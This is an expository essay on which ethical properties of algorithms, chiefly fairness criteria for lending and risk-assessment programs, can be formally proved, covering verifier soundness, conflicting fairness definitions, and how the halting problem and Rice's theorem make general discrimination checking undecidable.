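# Which ethical properties of algorithms can be formally proved, and when proof is undecidable or infeasible

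## What it means to prove something about a program

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program will or will not do. Engineers developed it to rule out ordinary faults, such as a crash or a wrong sum. Researchers have since applied it to ethical requirements, such as that a lending program never treat applicants differently because of their sex, or that an autonomous machine never break a rule its makers have set. Such proofs exist for some requirements and some programs but fail for others, for quite different reasons.

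The idea of proving something about a program is almost as old as the electronic computer. Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021) traces it to three articles: Alan Turing's from 1949 on checking a large routine, Robert Floyd's from 1967, and C. A. R. Hoare's from 1969.

### A small lending program

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine follows to turn an input into an output. Its input domain is the set of inputs it may receive. Here is a complete program for deciding on loans:

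```
input: income (a whole number from 0 to 99), group (A or B)
if income >= 40 then output "approve"
else output "reject"
```

The domain has 100 incomes and 2 groups, so 200 inputs in all.

A specification is an exact statement of what a program must or must not do. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a mathematical account of the permitted inputs and the output behaviour they require. If the lender wants the applicant's group never to change the decision, the specification is that for every whole number *i* from 0 to 99, the output on (*i*, A) equals the output on (*i*, B). *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Teuber and Beckert, 2023) states the same requirement for programs in general as P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u), for all groups g₁ and g₂ and all values u of the other inputs. This requirement is weak, since it does not mention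 the threshold of 40 and a program that rejected everybody would satisfy it.

One way to prove that the lending program meets the specification is to run it on all 200 inputs and compare the results in pairs. For incomes 0 to 39 both groups get "reject", and for incomes 40 to 99 both get "approve". That is 100 comparisons without a mismatch, and no other cases exist. This exhaustive proof requires only the ability to run the program, plus the knowledge that its output depends on nothing except its input. (If the program kept a hidden counter, or tossed a coin, one run per input would not be enough.)

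The other way is to read the code. The program's only test is whether income is at least 40, so any two applicants with the same income follow the same branch and get the same output. The argument doesn't involve the applicants' groups because the code never reads them. We call this the structural proof.

The structural proof is shorter, but it depends on how the programmer wrote the code. For example, a variant could approve members of group A if their income is at least 40 and members of group B if their income is more than 39. These conditions are equivalent for whole numbers, so the variant makes the same decisions as the original. But because the variant reads the group, the structural proof no longer applies, while the exhaustive proof still works.

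Real software can have the same feature. The German government publishes a Java program of about 1,500 lines that computes the wage tax employers must deduct. The program takes the employee's religious affiliation as an input because it also computes church tax. Teuber and Beckert asked whether religion might also affect the wage tax through a programming error. The program has 35 inputs, 21 of which can be arbitrary integers, so they could not test every combination. Instead, they applied Joana, a tool that analyses which inputs can influence which outputs, to the versions from 2015 to 2023. The fully automated analysis established that religion has no influence on the wage tax. This is the same kind of structural proof as before, applied to a program that few people would trust themselves to check by eye.

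### Why a test is weaker than a proof

A test runs the program on some inputs and compares the results with what the specification requires. Suppose somebody adds a line to the lending program that rejects members of group B whose income is exactly 57. A tester who picks ten of the hundred incomes at random, and tries each with both groups, has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. With 99 incomes the chance is still 1 per cent. Testing all hundred covers every possible input, so a program that passes is proved to meet the specification.

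Wilf and colleagues give a starker example, in which a program must recognise prime numbers but the only test is whether it returns "true" for 3. A program that returns "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else passes this test.

A test can, however, disprove a claim about a program. The program makes different decisions for (57, A) and (57, B), and this one pair is enough to refute the claim that group never matters. A concrete input, or pair of inputs, on which a program violates its specification is called a counterexample.

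The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra allowed exceptions in the same essay. One is to test every member of a finite domain. Another is to divide the inputs into classes, prove that the program treats all members of a class alike, and test one member of each. For the lending program, four runs would be enough, using one income below 40 and one of at least 40 for each of the two groups. But proving that the program treats all incomes below 40 alike requires reading the code.

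If income can be any whole number, with no upper limit, the exhaustive proof no longer works because the checking never ends. Somebody who stops at an income of one million has proved the claim only up to that point, and the program may still contain a line about group B and an income of 1,000,001. The structural proof needs no change because it never used the number 99.

No physical machine has unlimited integers. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) gives a different axiom for each of three ways a machine may handle a sum larger than it can hold. The machine may halt, keep the maximum value, or wrap around to zero. Suppose the programmer had written the test as "income + 1 >= 41", which is equivalent to the original in ordinary arithmetic. On a machine that wraps around, adding 1 to the largest possible income gives 0, so the program rejects an applicant with that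 income. A proof that everyone with an income of at least 40 gets a loan would therefore be valid for unlimited integers but false of that machine. The claim about groups would still hold, because the wrapping affects A and B in the same way.

### Formal systems and proof checkers

The two proofs above are in English, so a reader has to judge whether each step follows. In a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, a machine can check every step of a proof instead.

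The classic system for proving statements about programs is Hoare's. Its basic statement, P {Q} R, means that if P is true before program Q runs, then R is true when Q finishes. Under the axiom for assignment, for R to hold after the variable *x* takes the value of an expression *f*, R with *f* in place of *x* must hold beforehand. The rule of composition joins two programs when the result proved for the first is the precondition of the second. Under the rule of iteration, if each pass through a loop preserves some statement, that statement still holds after any number of passes, and the loop's condition is false once the loop has ended.

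Hoare's example is division by repeated subtraction. To divide *x* by *y*, the program sets the remainder *r* to *x* and the quotient *q* to 0. Then, as long as *y* is no larger than *r*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. Every pass preserves the equation *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*, because *r* decreases by *y* and *y* × *q* increases by *y*. When the loop ends, the equation still holds and *r* is less than *y*, so *q* and *r* are the correct quotient and remainder. The formal proof, which Hoare calls "excessively tedious", takes twelve lines, each an axiom, a lemma or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. It covers every pair of nonnegative integers, but Hoare makes explicit that it describes the result only if the program finishes. The program doesn't finish when *y* is 0, because the loop runs forever.

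A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal system and confirms that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Checking requires no insight into the subject, so it is much simpler than finding the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The institute called the moment historic and expected that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the proof would be arduous. An auditor of a lending program might be satisfied with knowing that a property has been proved, even without understanding the proof.

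That certainty is limited because, as Wayne puts it, a proof shows only that a program conforms to a specification, which may be wrong or may rest on an assumption that fails in practice. Hoare's proofs hold only if the implementation of the programming language, including the compiler and the hardware, obeys the axioms. The verification software may also contain errors. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator* (2021) observes that researchers commonly prove the logic behind a verification tool sound but leave the tool's own code unverified. Its remedy is to have the tool produce, for each run, a certificate that proves the result. The certificate checker then needs checking too, and *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) treats this regress as a reason to regard all software as only probabilistically verifiable. That is right in principle, but the regress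 matters less in practice when the last checker is small enough for many people to inspect, and it doesn't reduce a proof to the level of a handful of tests. Still, Donald Knuth gave a fair warning in 1977, repeated in University of Washington (2014) lecture slides, to beware of bugs in his code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it."

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that takes a program and a specification and reports whether the program satisfies the specification. Many verifiers also give a reason when they reject a program. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), a study of automatically written specifications, models a verifier as a function that returns either a tick or an input on which the program fails.

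A verifier is sound if it never approves a program that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every program that satisfies it. Wilf and colleagues express this with sets, where Y contains the programs that satisfy the specification and Z contains the programs that the verifier approves. Soundness means that Z is a subset of Y, and completeness means that Y is a subset of Z.

Meyer notes in *Soundness and Completeness* that a verifier can easily have either property without the other, by rejecting every program or by approving every program. The table applies the definitions to these two useless verifiers and to three better ones. The specification is the one about groups, and the programs are those that take an income from 0 to 99 and a group, always halt, and depend only on their input.

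| Verifier | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every program | No | Yes |
| Rejects every program | Yes | No |
| Tries ten incomes with both groups, approves if no pair differs | No | Yes |
| Approves if the code never reads the group | Yes | No |
| Runs all 200 inputs, approves if no pair differs | Yes | Yes |

Meyer warns that "sound" and "complete" have no meaning until someone defines what counts as a violation. A fraud check that sometimes blocks legitimate card payments is incomplete for the bank, which wants to stop fraud, but unsound for the customer, who wants legitimate payments to go through. For a fairness verifier, a violation is an unfair program, so an unsound verifier accepts some unfair programs and an incomplete one rejects some fair ones.

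If a verifier can't be both sound and complete, Meyer would keep soundness, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed error. But programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms, so a sound verifier also has to be close to complete if anyone is to adopt it. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) tested Boogie, a widely used verifier, on about 331,000 correct programs and 667,000 incorrect ones. Boogie approved none of the incorrect programs but rejected about 20 per cent of the correct ones, often, it seems, because they lacked the annotations that would have guided the proof.

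### Decidable and tractable questions

A question about a class of programs is decidable if some algorithm halts with the correct yes-or-no answer for every program in the class. The last verifier in the table shows that the question about groups is decidable for the small class considered there. The same question is undecidable for the class of all programs, for reasons that go back to Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever finishes.

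A property of programs is undecidable when no analyser can give the right answer for every program in a realistic language. Termination is undecidable in this sense, but an analyser can still correctly report that a loop ends if its exit condition is true from the start, and that it never ends if the condition is always false. Meyer complains of people who hear of an analyser that detects whether programs terminate and object that Turing proved such a thing impossible. Some authors also use "undecidable" in a different sense, for a statement that a formal system can neither prove nor refute, but "unprovable in that system" is the safer phrase.

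A decidable question can still take too long to answer in practice. If a form with *n* yes-or-no questions replaces the income field, there are 2ⁿ ways to fill it in. With ten questions, there are 1,024 possible forms, and a laptop can check them all almost instantly. With sixty, a computer that checks a billion forms a second needs about 37 years for one group, and each further question doubles the time.

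Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows at most as a polynomial in the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no questions. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. An algorithm takes exponential time if its running time grows like 2ⁿ, so that each unit added to the input multiplies the work.

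The question "does the group ever change the decision on this form?" is in NP. Finding an affected applicant may mean searching through 2ⁿ forms, but two quick runs of the program are enough to confirm one. Whether every question in NP is also in P is the P versus NP problem, which Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) puts as whether "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable". Most researchers suspect that the answer is no. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) reported that the problem was still unsolved in late November 2026, although AI models had proved an algebraic analogue of the suspected answer days earlier, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains.

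### Four questions to keep apart

When somebody claims that an ethical property of software can or cannot be proved, the claim may concern any of these:

1. Can anyone state the criterion exactly?
2. Can an algorithm decide it for every program in a given class?
3. Can anyone prove it for this particular program?
4. Can anyone afford the computation and labour that the proof takes?

The answers are easy for the lending program. The criterion can be written in one line, and an algorithm can decide whether any program of that small kind meets it. There are two proofs, and the more laborious one takes 200 runs of the program.

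A negative answer to one question generally leaves others open. No algorithm can decide for every program whether group affects the decision, but the lending program with unlimited incomes has a proof a few sentences long. For the sixty-question form, an algorithm exists, but running it by brute force takes decades. Feasibility also depends on the method, since analyzing the German tax program's code succeeded where exhaustive testing was infeasible.

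Proving that a program meets an ethical criterion first requires stating the criterion precisely. "Treat similar applicants alike" is neither true nor false of a program until someone specifies which applicants are similar and what treating them alike requires, and a verifier cannot supply either definition.

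## Turning an ethical criterion into a statement that can be proved

Ethical criteria for software differ in how much of a program's behaviour someone has to examine to judge whether it complies. A single decision can show that a program broke a ban, but judging whether a lender approves fewer women than men involves thousands of decisions and the people who applied. The table sorts criteria by how much behaviour has to be examined, gives examples for the lending program, and lists what each kind requires besides the program.

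| What the criterion concerns | Example | What it needs besides the program |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Never approve an income below 20 | A definition of the forbidden output |
| Pairs of runs | Similar applicants get similar decisions | A similarity measure |
| Rates in a population | Both groups have equal approval rates | A population model |
| How the decision comes about | Group has no influence, even through income | A causal model |
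| Effects in the world | Loans do not leave borrowers worse off | A model of consequences |

Perrier (2021), in *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability*, makes a coarser distinction, borrowed from moral philosophy, between criteria for the decision procedure ("algorithmic deontology") and criteria for its outcome ("algorithmic consequentialism"). "Outcome" is too broad a category for proof, because it covers a single output, an approval rate and a borrower's later bankruptcy, and proving a claim about each requires quite different information.

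### One run and two runs

A ban has the form "for every permitted input *x*, the output P(*x*) is not forbidden", and a single permitted input with a forbidden output refutes it. The precondition defines which inputs are permitted. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a precondition that rules out inputs describing someone as both a woman and a priest. The lending program obeys the ban in the table because it approves nobody with an income below 40. Bans are easy to make exact when the forbidden output is a number or a named action. "Never insult a customer" is harder, because somebody must first supply a test that recognises insults, and any proof then covers only what that test counts as an insult.

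By contrast, it takes two runs to violate the requirement that a person's group never change the decision. This kind of requirement is called attribute independence, and a feature that is not supposed to affect the decision, such as sex or ethnicity, is called a protected attribute. Computer scientists call a property that compares several runs a hyperproperty. Albarghouthi and colleagues describe such properties as notoriously hard to verify, but existing methods can prove attribute independence for real classifiers.

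A program's input determines what counts as one run. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) defines fairness for a whole distribution of resources, so one run is enough to judge a program that divides subsidies among six applicants. Suppose two of the six need 10, two need 20 and two need 30. If everyone receives 30, the result satisfies what the paper calls equality (all receive the same) and equity (each receives at least what they need), but not strict equity (each receives exactly what they need). If each applicant instead receives exactly what they need, the result satisfies equity and strict equity but not equality.

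### Similar people, similar outcomes

Attribute independence compares only people whose records are identical except for the protected attribute. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that this criterion is too permissive, because other features may be highly correlated with the protected one. A lender barred from using ethnicity can reach much the same decisions using postcodes.

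Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a wider requirement, now known as individual fairness, under which any two people who are similar for the task at hand must be treated similarly. Their exact version is

D(M*x*, M*y*) ≤ d(*x*, *y*) for all people *x* and *y*.

Here d(*x*, *y*) is the distance between two people, from 0 if they are alike to 1 if they have nothing relevant in common. M*x* is the set of probabilities of each possible outcome the program can give person *x*, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest D is the difference between the two people's chances of approval. Attribute independence is the special case in which d is 0 for two people who differ only in the protected attribute and 1 for any other pair.

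Suppose the lender sets d to the difference in income divided by 20, with a maximum of 1. Applicants with incomes of 39 and 40 are then 0.05 apart. But the lending program always rejects the first and approves the second, so their outcomes are 1 apart and the program violates the condition. Any program that decides on income without randomness also violates it, unless it gives everybody the same answer, because somewhere two neighbouring incomes get different answers. A lottery can satisfy the condition. For example, the chance of approval could be zero up to an income of 30, rise by 5 percentage points per unit of income between 30 and 50, and stay at 100% above that. Dwork and colleagues use randomised classifiers for this reason, though applicants may not find a random decision fairer.

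Albarghouthi and colleagues formalise the same idea more leniently, by requiring that similar people have only a small probability of getting different decisions. Suppose "similar" means belonging to the same group with incomes one unit apart, and all 99 such pairs of incomes are equally likely. The lending program gives different decisions in one pair of the 99, about 1 per cent, so it passes this version of "treat similar people similarly" if the lender tolerates 5 per cent, although it fails the stricter one.

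The choice of D matters too. If one applicant has a 1 per cent chance of approval and another has a 3 per cent chance, the difference is only 0.02. Dwork and colleagues also consider a measure based on the logarithm of the ratio between the chances, which puts the two about 1.1 apart because one is three times as likely to be approved.

The hardest part is finding d. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they expected it to be public and open to revision. They acknowledge that justifying access to such a measure is among the most challenging aspects of their framework. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two job applicants with one year of experience each, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. Someone has to put a number on the difference between the degrees, and on the difference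 between every other combination of qualifications. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers asking a panel of experts to rate a small sample of pairs. No method can guarantee the full condition from a sample, because the unrated pairs could have any distance, so the paper aims for a weaker guarantee that can still be proved.

### Rates across a population

Group parity requires a specified relation between the rates at which groups receive a decision, such as equal approval rates. A lending program's approval rate depends on who applies, so a proof of group parity needs a population model, which is a probability distribution over the people the program is applied to.

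Suppose group A's incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 99. The program approves the 60 incomes from 40 to 99, so 60 per cent of group A get a loan. For group B, consider two populations, one with incomes spread evenly from 0 to 79 and the other from 0 to 59.

| Incomes in group B | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio of B to A | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 79 | 60% | 40 of 80 = 50% | 0.83 | Passes |
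| 0 to 59 | 60% | 20 of 60 = 33% | 0.56 | Fails |

The four-fifths rule in the last column is an American rule of thumb for hiring, used here only as a convenient threshold for lending. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported on 9 December 2026 that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, employers can still be liable for disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group even unintentionally.

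The program is the same in both rows of the table, so its code alone cannot settle whether it passes. A proof that it passes depends on both the program and the population model, and it no longer applies once the applicants change. Albarghouthi and colleagues suggest that a government agency could publish the model, perhaps based on census data, so that companies do not each choose a convenient one.

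When group B's incomes run from 0 to 59, the lender could equalise the approval rates by lowering the threshold to 24 for group B alone, which approves 36 of its 60 incomes, or 60 per cent. But the program would violate attribute independence at every income from 24 to 39. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) distinguishes treatment disparity, where the rule formally treats groups differently, from impact disparity, where the outcomes differ. Separate thresholds remove impact disparity by introducing treatment disparity. To pass the four-fifths rule with a single threshold, the lender must lower it to 23, which gives approval rates of 77 and about 62 per cent.

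Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to equal approval rates. A lender can achieve them by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other. And if the groups repay their loans at different rates, the requirement forbids even a perfect lender, who approves exactly those people who will repay. Other criteria therefore take into account what actually happens to people. Each of the following requires some quantity to be the same in both groups:

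| Criterion | Quantity that must be equal |
|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Share approved among people who would repay |
| Equalized odds | Share approved among people who would repay, and share approved among people who would default |
| Predictive parity | Share who turn out to default among people the program labels high-risk |
| Calibration | Share who turn out to default among people with the same risk score, for every score |

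All four need a population model that also includes repayment. A lender never observes whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so part of this model has to be an estimate.

### Why the criteria conflict

These criteria conflicted in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct and that the first followed from the second.

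Her argument uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- The base rate *p* is the share of people who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk.

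In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels *pN*(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. These correct labels make up a share PPV of all high-risk labels, so the number of wrong ones is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation holds for any tool that labels at least one reoffender high-risk, provided some people in the group do not reoffend. Suppose two groups of 2,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

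| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 175 | 70 |
| Do not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 0.175 | about 0.044 |

People in the first group who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get the high-risk label. The tool's designer cannot equalise the false positive rates without giving up equal PPV or equal FNR, because *p*, PPV and FNR together determine FPR. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, which Chouldechova analysed, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPV and equal FNR, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

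The equation also shows the exceptions. If the base rates are equal, all the other quantities can be equal too. If PPV is 1, the middle factor is zero and nobody in either group gets a false high-risk label, though the tool could still miss half of the future reoffenders in each group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for risk scores that closes this last gap. They require scores to be calibrated within each group, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30 per cent chance of reoffending in either group. They also require the average score of people who will reoffend to be the same in both groups, and likewise for people who will not. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The tool that finds half of the reoffenders and flags no one else fails the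 calibration condition. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, a third of the people it does not flag in the first group reoffend, but only a ninth in the second, so no single score for these people can be calibrated in both groups.

When base rates are equal, a tool can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, though this gives a judge no information about any particular defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the three conditions can hold even approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

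This proof covers all imperfect predictors, including human judges, and doesn't require access to anyone's code. If a regulator writes all three conditions into one specification and the population model has unequal base rates, a verifier can reject any imperfect predictor without examining it. The theorem doesn't determine which condition to drop, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one. It also takes the base rates as given. Their paper describes recidivism as future arrest, so if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ even if the groups behave the same way.

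### How a decision comes about and what it leads to

A rule that the lending program must never read the applicant's group would forbid the variant that reads it but makes the same decisions as the original. No test of the variant's outputs could reveal the violation, but anyone who reads the code can see it.

A stricter rule would also forbid group from influencing the decision indirectly. Suppose that employers pay members of group B 10 less than they would pay the same people in group A. An applicant from group B who earns 35 is then refused the loan because of their group, since in group A they would have earned 45 and got it. The program still satisfies attribute independence, because changing the group on the form while leaving the income at 35 does not change the decision. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* describes a version of individual fairness that covers such cases by comparing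 each person with who they would have been if the protected attribute were different.

This comparison requires a causal model, which specifies what influences what. If group B earns less only because its members happen to be younger, and employers pay both groups the same at each age, the applicant who earns 35 would have earned 35 in group A as well. The lender's records could be identical in both cases. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint statistics of the protected attribute, the prediction and the actual outcome. They prove that such criteria cannot distinguish some situations that differ in causal structure and, intuitively, in fairness. Equal approval rates and equalized odds are oblivious, so anyone who wants to rule out indirect influence has to defend causal assumptions that these statistics cannot confirm.

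Criteria about a program's effects in the world need a model of how people use its output. Chouldechova considers a court that gives the minimum sentence to low-risk defendants and the maximum to high-risk ones. The difference between two groups' average sentences is then the maximum sentence minus the minimum, multiplied by the difference in the shares labelled high-risk. With the false positive rates calculated above and sentences of one and three years, people in the first group who would not reoffend serve about three months longer on average than their counterparts in the second. If the authorities used the same scores to decide who gets extra support, a false positive might count as a benefit.

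Some of the relevant facts may not be known to anyone. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction. The work is harmless as far as anyone can tell, until a new pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction makes the same knowledge dangerous. The reliability of a proof that the assistance is harmless would depend on how accurately it modelled the world's pathogens.

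### What exact statements leave out

A program can satisfy an exact criterion but miss its purpose. Suppose again that incomes run from 0 to 99 in group A and from 0 to 59 in group B, and that a lender approves everyone with an income from 30 to 79 and rejects everyone else. This program never reads the group, so it satisfies attribute independence. It approves exactly half of each group, so it also satisfies group parity. But it achieves parity by rejecting the applicants with the twenty highest incomes in group A, which is not what people usually want when they ask for fair lending.

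Some authors think that this gap between specification and intention can't be closed. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, distinguishes between the question of what people want from intelligent machines and the "intermediate problem" of saying it precisely enough for a machine to interpret. Fox suggests that Bertrand Russell would have thought this intermediate problem insurmountable, since Russell held that "everything precise is so remote from everything that we normally think".

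Großmann objects that there may be no settled intention to capture. People disagree about which values an AI system should follow, and their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they value. Values also change over time, partly under the influence of the AI systems themselves. Even narrow targets involve contested choices. For example, researchers who removed gender bias from a language model's word associations had to judge which associations were harmful stereotypes. They broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". One response is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, but Großmann replies that someone then has to define a fair process.

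These objections hold for specifications meant to capture all of fairness or human values, but they have less force against partial ones. Fox allows that people might agree overwhelmingly on a few demands, such as keeping some control over intelligent systems, without settling everything else. Großmann argues that nobody can certify alignment in open-ended use, but accepts that systems can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The proof that religion has no influence on the German wage tax, for example, rules out one particular injustice, though it doesn't show that the tax is just. People with very different views about taxation can agree that ruling out this injustice was worthwhile.

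Exact definitions can also make it easier to see what a disagreement is about. ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about COMPAS because they were measuring different things, and the definitions made clear that the dispute was about which errors matter most. The definitions couldn't settle that dispute because, as Chouldechova stresses, fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

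The case for partial specifications is strongest when the criterion is a minimum that almost everyone accepts, such as attribute independence for religion in a tax program. The case is weaker when criteria conflict. If base rates differ between groups, a proof that an imperfect risk tool satisfies predictive parity usually implies that its error rates are unequal, but the vendor may mention only predictive parity in the certificate.

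## Why no procedure can judge every program

Even when a criterion is exact, no general tool can correctly determine whether an arbitrary lending program ever treats applicants differently because of their group. The proof shows that such a tool could also be used to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops running, which is known to be impossible.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, as Hoare's division program does when the divisor is 0. The halting problem is to find an algorithm that takes the text of any program and an input, and always correctly determines in finite time whether the program halts on that input.

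Running a program and watching it cannot always determine whether it halts, as Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) explain in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. If the program halts at step *N*, the watcher sees it halt and answers "yes", but if it never halts, the watcher waits forever and gives no answer. A procedure that always gave the right answer would have to recognise every endless run in advance, and no procedure can do this.

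To see why, suppose somebody has written a perfect checker called Halts. A programmer could then use it inside another program:

```
Contrary
input: the text of a program p
if Halts(p, p) = "yes" then loop forever
else stop
```

Halts(p, p) returns whether p halts when its input is its own text. This input is odd but legitimate, since a program that counts words can count the words in its own code. If Contrary halts when run on its own text, Halts must have returned "no", which was wrong. If it runs forever, Halts must have returned "yes", which was also wrong. So a perfect Halts can't exist.

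The argument does not depend on how Halts works or how long it takes, so faster computers make no difference. Any real halting checker must sometimes give a wrong answer or none at all. Englert and colleagues add that every such checker fails on infinitely many cases. If one failed on only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of the right answers for those cases and have a perfect checker, which is impossible.

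Computer scientists usually attribute the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper, as Lucas (2021) notes in *The origins of the halting problem*. According to Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, the problems Turing proved undecidable there include a closely related one, whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Each problem translates easily into the other. The printing problem is close to that of checking whether a program obeys an ethical ban on ever producing a certain output.

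### From halting to discrimination

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the difficulty extends beyond halting to semantic properties, which depend only on what a program outputs for each input. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given semantic property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Here is the proof for attribute independence. Take any program Q and any input *w*, and write this lending program:

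```
input: income, group
run Q on w and ignore the result
if group = A then output "approve"
else output "reject"
```

If Q halts on *w*, the lending program then approves everyone in group A and rejects everyone in group B. If Q never halts on *w*, the lending program never gets past its first instruction and gives no output to anybody, so no two applicants get different outputs. The program therefore discriminates exactly when Q halts on *w*.

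Suppose somebody had a perfect discrimination checker. To find out whether Q halts on *w*, they would write the lending program and give its text to the checker, without running it. If the checker answered "discriminates", Q would halt, and if not, Q would run forever. This would solve the halting problem for every Q and *w*, which is impossible. Computer scientists call such a translation of one problem into another a reduction.

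The same proof works for other semantic properties with a small change. Take a program that never outputs anything and a second program, chosen so that exactly one of them has the property. Then put "run Q on *w*" in front of the second program. The combined program behaves like the second program if Q halts on *w* and like the silent one if it doesn't, so a checker for the property would again solve the halting problem.

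A lender that never answers anybody is a strange example of fairness, and a regulator might accept only software that always reaches a decision. If incomes have no upper limit, that doesn't help either:

```
input: income, group
run Q on w, but for no more steps than the income
if Q has halted and group = B then output "reject"
else if income >= 40 then output "approve"
else output "reject"
```

This program decides every application. If Q never halts, the program makes the same decisions as the original lending program. If Q halts after 5,000 steps, the program rejects every member of group B with an income of 5,000 or more and approves members of group A with the same incomes. A checker that was right about all programs of this kind would also solve the halting problem.

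### What the theorem assumes

The checker has to be right about every program in a language that can express any computation. If a checker only has to handle a narrower class of programs, that class may not include constructions like the two above.

The problem also requires either the running time or the number of possible inputs to be unbounded. The program that runs Q to the end may run forever, so it would cause the same problem even with only 200 possible inputs. The program that limits the number of steps always answers, so it causes the problem only if there is no limit on the incomes it can be given. If a program always answers and has only 200 possible inputs, running it on all of them settles the question.

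The property must be semantic, meaning that it concerns what the program does. "The code never reads the group" is a property of the text, and a simple search of the text decides it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the same exception for structural properties in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, giving the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. But he argues that the properties relevant to alignment are semantic, because safety concerns what a system does. Most of the fairness criteria are also semantic. Once the similarity measure or the population model is fixed, individual fairness and group parity depend only on the program's outputs.

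Finally, some programs must have the property and others must lack it. If every program had it, a checker could approve them all unread.

### Finding violations and confirming their absence

Suppose a lending program always returns a decision and accepts any whole number as an income. A regulator can test incomes 0, 1, 2 and so on, comparing the decisions for two groups of applicants at each income. If the program treats the groups differently at some income, the search will eventually find that income. If it doesn't, the search never ends, so it never confirms that the program is fair.

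No method can confirm every fair program of this kind without also confirming some unfair ones. If one could, the regulator could run it alongside the search for counterexamples. One of the two would always finish, so together they would determine whether any program of this kind discriminates, which no procedure can do.

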